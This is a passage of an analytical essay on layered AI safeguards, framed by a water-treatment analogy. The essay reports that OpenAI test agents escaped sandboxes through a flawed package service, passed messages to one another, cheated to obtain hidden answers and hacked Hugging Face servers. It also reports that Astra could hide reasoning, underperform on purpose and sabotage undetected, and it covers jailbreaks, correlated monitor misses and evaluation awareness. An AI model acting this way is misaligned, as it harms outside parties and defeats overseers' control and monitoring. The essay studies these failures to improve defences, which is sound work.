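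Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Adding the rules to that judge therefore reduced misses much more than adding the other judge did, even though the rules missed more on their own.

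Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers, which is how many independent safeguards of typical quality would produce the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For two safeguards, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two judges' miss rates have a geometric mean of 0.105, and their joint miss rate is 0.052, so they count as ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. The rules and one judge count as about 2.1 layers, which is above 2 because their misses overlapped slightly less than chance would predict.

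The judges could also send an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. The table gives the results first with these actions counted as caught, then with them counted as missed.

| Stack | Equivalent layers, "sent to a human" counted as caught | Equivalent layers, "sent to a human" counted as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic judges | 1.21–1.32 | 1.22–1.32 |
| OpenAI judge and one Anthropic judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
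| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

Four judges therefore gave less protection than two independent ones would have. The figures in the last row are very uncertain because only two dangerous actions got past all five layers.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and paired it with each of the other four. Each pair counted as only 1.26 to 1.34 layers when actions sent to a human were treated as missed.

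Like the correlation, the count can be misleading when miss rates differ. Two safeguards that miss 1% and 20% of cases count as about 1.5 layers even when their misses overlap completely. Yang therefore reports, beside each count, the value that complete overlap would produce. That value is close to 1 for most pairs in the table, and the judge pairs are closer to complete overlap than to independence.

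A developer who rents a model to act as a judge may not know which model is responding. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field that named the model. A developer who had not recorded that field would have attributed those 36 batches to Opus 5. The rules' failures were still almost independent of both versions' failures.

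### Why the rules did not pass a test of independence

The rules and judges had correlations close to zero, but Yang does not conclude that they fail independently, because failing to detect a connection is weaker evidence than ruling one out. To rule out a large connection, the study set a limit in advance, under which one layer's miss could at most double or halve the odds that the other also missed.

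None of the four pairs of rules and judge met this requirement. The rules and the OpenAI judge missed only two dangerous actions together, so the data for that pair were compatible with anything from about a third of the original odds to ten times the original odds. Three of the four pairs would have had too little data to meet the requirement even if the measured connection had been exactly zero.

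A looser test required only a correlation below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did a pair of judges whose misses were plainly connected. Yang had included pairs of judges to check whether the test worked, and rejected it because this pair passed.

More data would help, but the amount needed grows quickly as safeguards improve. Suppose two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same action about once in a million. Researchers would need millions of labelled dangerous actions to see more than a few joint misses. At NASA, Butler and Finelli similarly found in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates have to be extremely low.

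The rules missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions involving cloud systems and other areas they did not target, compared with about 6% in the other two collections. The developers had tuned the rules on one of those two collections and added rules after finding gaps with the other. At a miss rate of 52.9%, even a perfectly independent rule layer would let through about half of what a judge missed, a reduction of less than 0.3 logs.

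The overlap also increased on a collection of risky commands from another research team. The rules missed 77% of these commands, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. When the rules were paired with a judge, their overlap was about halfway between independence and complete overlap. The two layers may therefore have been nearly independent on the original actions partly because both were good at the task.

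Writing more rules did not necessarily help either. An extra set for cloud systems cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every stack of three judges already caught the additional actions the new rules blocked. The new rules therefore gave those stacks no extra protection, which a developer who looked only at the rules' score would not have seen.

### When "sent to a human" counts as caught

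Much of the uncertainty about the judges came from one scoring decision, whether to count a dangerous action as caught when a layer sent it to a human. The OpenAI judge did this with 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other layer. Unless a human checks the action and stops it, the referral is only a warning, like the unsafe test results that Walkerton's laboratory telephoned to Stan Koebel. The study had no human reviewers, so Yang reports every result both ways. Five conclusions reversed or weakened depending on how the referrals were counted.

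| Result for the OpenAI judge or its pairs | Sent to a human counts as caught | Sent to a human counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the other judges | 0.15–0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions it catches that the other three judges all miss | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for its pairs with other judges | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

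The third row compares all the judges on one of the three collections. In every row, counting these actions as caught makes the OpenAI judge look more useful. Its accuracy goes from by far the highest of the judges to ordinary. A developer needs to know what reviewers do with the actions they receive before deciding which column applies.

### Hard cases and common origins

Software engineers had faced the same question decades earlier. They hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by a vote among the versions. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently.

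Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, then ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were individually reliable, and six never failed, but some inputs caused eight versions to fail at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when working alone. When asked which parts had been difficult, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

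*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three that voted. Voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been around 0.00015%, less than a twentieth of the reported rate.

Critics argued that stricter development methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA group had tested programs written with methods closely related to those the critics recommended, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

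In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They collected 48 working versions of the same program, written in three programming languages by five coding systems using a range of models. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

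Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. Much of this benefit came from outvoting one very poor version, which had 10,469 failures. Without that version, the average for single versions would have been about 173.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with more varied tasks, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values allowed, where engineers often most want a backup.

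Several safeguards can miss the same case because the case is hard or because a shared cause makes them all fail. Knight and Leveson mention a pure example of a shared cause, an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The two explanations are much harder to separate for AI safeguards.

Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses by AI judges to difficulty, depending on the scoring rule and on which other layers the study used to decide what was hard. The rest need not come from a shared mechanism, because the measure of difficulty is imperfect. The study tested one possible mechanism, a shared weakness for disguised commands, but two judges missed these together less often than plainly written commands, although the main test rested on three joint misses at most. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not isolate a shared mechanism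 either, and suggest changing the chatbot while keeping its safeguards the same.

The programs written by AI agents show why the distinction can be hard to draw. Most of the faults that Ron and colleagues found concerned two of the specification's 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The geometry was difficult, but these agents also took the same wrong shortcut. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

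Overlapping training data may explain why models learn the same shortcuts. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that entirely separate companies can train their models on much of the same public text. He also cites Goel and colleagues' finding that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, better judges will each miss fewer cases, but a larger share of their misses will coincide.

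Ghanem proposes a direct test for an AI model that checks another model's code. Researchers would compare the checker's miss rate on flaws the other model introduced with its miss rate on flaws somebody else planted. A higher rate on the first kind would suggest that the two models share a blind spot, if both kinds of flaw are equally hard to find. Nobody has yet measured this across models that write, defend and test the same software, and Ghanem presents the idea that they fail together as a hypothesis.

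### Attackers choose their route

The comparison with water is weakest when someone is trying to get past the safeguards. Unlike a pathogen, which does not choose its route through a water supply, an attacker who knows how a stack works can defeat it. Researchers call an attacker who responds to the safeguards an adaptive adversary.

Such an attacker undermines the usual calculations for redundant systems. As Alotaibi and Ahmed explain, those calculations assume that cases arrive in a fixed mix, even if nobody knows what it is. A water engineer can estimate how often storms occur and design for a severe one, but a joint miss rate measured last month may not hold once attackers adapt.

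The guard model's measured effect on Vicuna depended heavily on the attack. The first attack obtained 74% of behaviours without safeguards and 3% past the guard model, a reduction of about 1.4 logs. A second kind of attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, obtained 22% without safeguards and 19% past the guard model, a reduction of less than 0.1 logs. Changes in the weather would not alter chlorine's effect on *E. coli* this much.

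Using similar safeguards is also riskier against an adaptive adversary than against random faults. Ghanem argues that when a system is built from one family of models, a weakness attackers find in one part may also exist in the others. Using different safeguards still helps, but tests with a weak attacker tend to make safeguards look more different than they are. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend naming the attack and the protected model beside every figure, and treating results from a weaker attacker as an upper limit on how different the safeguards are.

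The objection applies less to accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake is not looking for an action that both the rules and the judges will miss. Yang's experiment is closer to that situation because it had no adaptive attacker, although people and AI models wrote the test actions, and real mistakes may include a different mix of actions. For accidents, a developer can use joint miss rates much as a water engineer uses records of past failures. This no longer works if the agent tries to avoid detection, because the hazard then adapts as well.

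## Observation of deployed AI systems

In laboratory experiments, researchers can count how often two safeguards miss the same case, but they choose the cases. Two events in the summer of 2026 tested safeguards in use. In June, Anthropic released a model with unusually strict safeguards and withdrew it three days later. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. Investigators treating these events like a waterborne disease outbreak would ask which barriers failed, whether they failed for the same reason, who knew, and what difference earlier action would have made. Most of the answers come from the companies involved.

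### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic had kept an earlier model of this class from the public because such models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Fable's new classifiers cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

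Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive. A student whose harmless chemistry question sets off a classifier gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so Anthropic could accept flagging many harmless requests. The closest equivalent in a water supply is a second source, like the northern plant that let Milwaukee close its southern one. The backup has to be safer against the hazard in question, and Anthropic reasons that a weaker model is less able to give dangerous help.

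In Anthropic's early data, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes both correct and false alarms. Since dangerous requests are rare, most of the alarms could be false even if the classifiers caught every dangerous one. The figure also counts a session once no matter how many of its requests are rerouted, and it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through.

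Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief test. A thousand hours is a modest amount of testing for a public product, since 10,000 users trying for six minutes each would match it.

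Anthropic also built in what it calls a safety margin. The classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. California's four extra logs of treatment serve a similar purpose. Unlike California, Anthropic doesn't quantify its margin and only illustrates it with a diagram.

### Suspension and return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended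 both models for everyone.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. This is a reduction of at least 2 logs, but only for one technique that everyone involved already knew. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic set up a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks, promised that a team would watch for these reports around the clock, and offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

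The classifiers clearly failed, but it is less clear whether safety training failed too. Fable answered the requests, but Anthropic regards them as routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only as part of the safety margin, so training may never have taught the model to refuse them. If so, the classifiers were the only barrier to these requests, much as San Diego's reuse plant had only one barrier against nitrate.

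Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It adds that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the company that most needed the controls lifted. It also leaves open whether a person who found one way through the margin could have gone further.

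Nobody had settled beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer or a government acts. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily people can find out about it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, yet it led to the model being withdrawn worldwide.

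As a response the withdrawal was complete and quick, because Anthropic had not published Fable's weights, but it fell on every legitimate user.

### Fewer biology alarms

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. Makers of a live vaccine, for instance, have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a classifier that can tell such cases apart would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

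On 7 August Anthropic announced a replacement classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then used the rules to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version rerouted about 85% fewer biology-related requests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (by then Opus 5), so professional biologists still can't use Fable for much of their work.

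The published figure measures the drop in reroutings but not any loss of protection. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and ambiguous requests, but it gives no miss rate. If the old classifier caught 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, the new one might catch 99 or 90, and reroutings could fall by 85% either way. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from ambiguous ones, which would mean little loss of protection, but only a miss rate measured on the same test could confirm this.

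Monitoring backs up the classifiers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Covered models* describes a later exception, under which some business customers can temporarily use Fable without retention. They are meant to move to a system that combines automated monitoring with the option of keeping the retained data on infrastructure they control. Customer-controlled storage solves a privacy problem, but investigators would then depend on the monitored party to preserve the evidence. Given the falsified records at Walkerton, that is hard to recommend without an independent copy.

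### How test agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI attributes most of what followed to the research model.

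The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. So that they could install software, OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched packages from outside. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this service and used it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. Some looked for the test's solutions at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they used other previously unknown flaws and access keys that people had left exposed online to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy some private data.

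No person had told the agents to do this, and it didn't improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

| Barrier | State during the incident |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Some training tasks had rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and the behaviour became more common |
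| Classifiers and automatic review of actions | Switched off, so that the test would measure the models' full ability |
| Sandboxes and network limits | Running, but open to attack through the package service |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | In use elsewhere at OpenAI, but not on these tests |
| Network security alerts | Working; they detected suspicious activity three times |
| Response | Staff let the test continue in June, and repaired the service and restarted the test in July |

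The package service was a common cause of failure in the strict sense. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but a flaw in this one service caused both barriers to fail, as poor coagulation caused settling and filtration to fail in Milwaukee. OpenAI had worsened the problem by giving many workloads the same credential for the service.

The classifiers and reasoning monitors failed for a different reason. OpenAI had not applied them to these tests. In the downtime model used for water treatment, they were down 100% of the time, so their performance in OpenAI's products made no difference. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the classifiers, since leaving them on would have understated what the models could do. But a water engineer who takes a filter out of service for a test does not send the water into the mains. With the other safeguards absent, OpenAI's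 tests relied on containment alone.

OpenAI later estimated what the missing safeguards would have achieved. The instructions and software that surround its products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold, or over 2 logs. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case tested. OpenAI's current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These estimates are probably optimistic, because OpenAI made them after studying the incident and, for some of its reviews, had tuned its monitors to recognise exactly this behaviour.

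### Six weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What was visible | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it could continue |
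| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff blocked the known routes and rebuilt the service; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again by a new route | OpenAI did not detect this until later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
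| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the test, and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Monitoring worked, and the staff on call correctly identified the source, but they misjudged what the alert meant, much as officials in Milwaukee had treated cloudy water as a matter of appearance. Staff also made the early July repair without understanding that the agents had been cooperating. The repair closed the routes that staff knew about and wiped the agents' messages as a side effect, but the agents found another way out within a day or so of the restart.

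O'Connor estimated how many illnesses an earlier warning would have prevented at Walkerton. The estimate for this break-in is cruder. Pausing the test on 27 June until someone had read the messages would probably have prevented the break-in. It would not have changed the model, which had learned in training to look for ways around obstacles and might have done so again in the next test.

Difficult tasks made the behaviour much more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. AISI saw something similar when it accidentally set a model an impossible hacking task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off an alert but did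 no damage.

An unsolvable task may therefore strain several safeguards at once, as a storm does in a catchment. It is easier to deal with than a storm because developers can check that tasks have solutions, and OpenAI now also trains models to report a broken task or stop.

### What the training pause changed

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the changes: tighter isolation and network limits, wider monitoring, and stricter standards for how models behave during training. Smaller-scale work then resumed under the new controls, but OpenAI delayed its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

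According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and put monitors on all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. Monitoring had previously been patchy in the research model's training and tests. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

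The most useful change may be that staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have been paused unless someone could justify continuing. A pause within half an hour would also have limited the damage in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single server to administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, like the automatic pump shut-off that Walkerton lacked.

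OpenAI's report concludes that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls, which is close to what O'Connor asked for in 2002. The new design limits network access separately at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster, so that a single compromised service should no longer open both. OpenAI plans to use its own models to search continuously for gaps in these barriers. Building the tester from the same model as the agents it guards against may help, because it is likely to find the gaps they would find, although a shared origin is usually a weakness in a safeguard.

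### Astra behaves better and is harder to watch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but a different model from the same family was among those that broke into OpenAI's research systems on 19 July.

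OpenAI protects Astra against misuse by combining the model's refusals with classifiers, later review of suspicious activity, and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone therefore provide about 1.1 logs of protection on this test, up from 0.4.

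OpenAI relies first on training and then on monitoring to guard against harmful actions that the model initiates. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Because OpenAI based the test on the incident and had been training its models on lessons from it, the result is better evidence that Astra would avoid a similar incident than that it would avoid new kinds of harmful action.

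OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors all external use in which Astra works with tools, and that this takes significant computing power. Classifiers read the model's reasoning and actions and stop a task that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops without this option. Because the monitor can act before harm occurs, it is more like an automatic shut-off than a weekly water sample. OpenAI warns that the monitor will also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

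The same overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests where it told the model to hide, and that Astra is otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

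If a newer model attempts fewer harmful actions but the monitor misses a larger share of them, the amount of undetected harm can stay the same. Suppose the older model attempts ten harmful actions in a million tasks and the monitor misses 10% of them, so it flags nine and misses one. If the newer model attempts five and the monitor misses 20%, flags fall by more than half, to four, but one action still goes undetected. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Given the other tests, better behaviour is the more likely explanation, but the flag count alone cannot prove it, just as clean coliform tests in Milwaukee could not show that the water was free of *Cryptosporidium*.

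The problem extends beyond OpenAI. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in the models AISI tests before release, some faster than AISI had expected.

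Microbes cannot choose whether they affect a chlorine residual, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model to write down what matters. OpenAI concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes AI monitors as working alongside traditional security or network monitoring, which can detect what an agent does even if its written reasoning leaves it out. On 27 June, a network alert caught OpenAI's agents. The combination adds less protection the more often both kinds of monitor miss the same action.

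### Models that suspect a test

Taking a sample does not change how water behaves, but an operator may act differently when being checked, as Stan Koebel did when he adjusted the chlorine before an announced inspection. An AI model is like both the water and the operator, because developers sample its behavior and it can detect that they are doing so.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, warns that advanced agents are becoming more aware of being evaluated. A model that can deceive people and recognise a test may behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

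Testing can provide much less evidence if a model suspects that it is being tested. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 independent test cases, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases is, with 95% confidence, below about 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those cases, and its behaviour in them is no guide to its behaviour in real use, only the other 40 count. The upper bound then rises to about 7%.

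That is the pessimistic reading. A model's reasoning can raise the possibility that it is being tested without changing its behavior. It might also raise that possibility just as often in real use, in which case doing so would not help the model distinguish tests from real use.

Researchers have tried to measure the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, by subtracting a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. Measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to 8%, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong. Subtracting the pattern might also have disturbed other things in the model, so 8% is not necessarily its rate of misbehaviour in real use, but the increase is good reason not to rely on the original 0%.

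Monitoring in real use avoids part of this problem because the model is doing real work. But the monitor still has to recognise misbehaviour, and a model that expects to be watched may be careful in real use too.

### Outside checks and uncounted near misses

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike checked the main findings of OpenAI's investigation into the July incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report.

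In Europe, a Code of Practice sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, describe it measure by measure. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs takes on obligations for models that could cause harm on a large scale:

- It must keep a written framework for finding, assessing and reducing such risks, review it at least once a year, and show it unredacted to the European Commission's AI Office.
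- It must keep watching a model after release, for example by collecting user feedback and information about breaches.
- It must give several independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought.
- If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

Giving outside evaluators access to AI systems addresses the weakness at Walkerton, where the people who ran the water supply also provided most of the measurements. But evaluators who read a model's chain of thought rely on the same text as the developer's monitors. If models learn to leave things out of that text, both checks weaken.

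The Code also fits released products better than research models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) recognises that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but proposes to work out good practice with the companies instead of imposing requirements.

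Much therefore depends on what developers choose to disclose, and when. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, the day after discovering it. Ten days later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that the company had found more affected outside services than it first reported, and the missed warnings of May and June came out only in late August. Investigations take time, so the delays need not mean concealment, but an analyst who relied on the first announcement would have underestimated how many barriers had failed. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for voluntarily publishing alarming details in August 2026, but added that his favourable view assumes the company has not left out the worst.

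Near misses become public even less regularly. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, it described how another pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Like outbreak surveys, such reports leave out the times when the same safeguards worked.

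AISI has provided one of the few exceptions, after an incident of its own. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that agents were given internet access in a hacking test to match a real attacker's tools, and that some acted against real people and systems. Forkast reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, or about 8% of runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol, but a fair comparison would need the number of runs for each. The 8% applies to hacking tests with an open internet connection, and ordinary use is probably much safer. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, then resumed most of its work around the end of September. Because AISI also counted the runs without unsanctioned actions,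 a second count under the new rules could show whether the changes worked.
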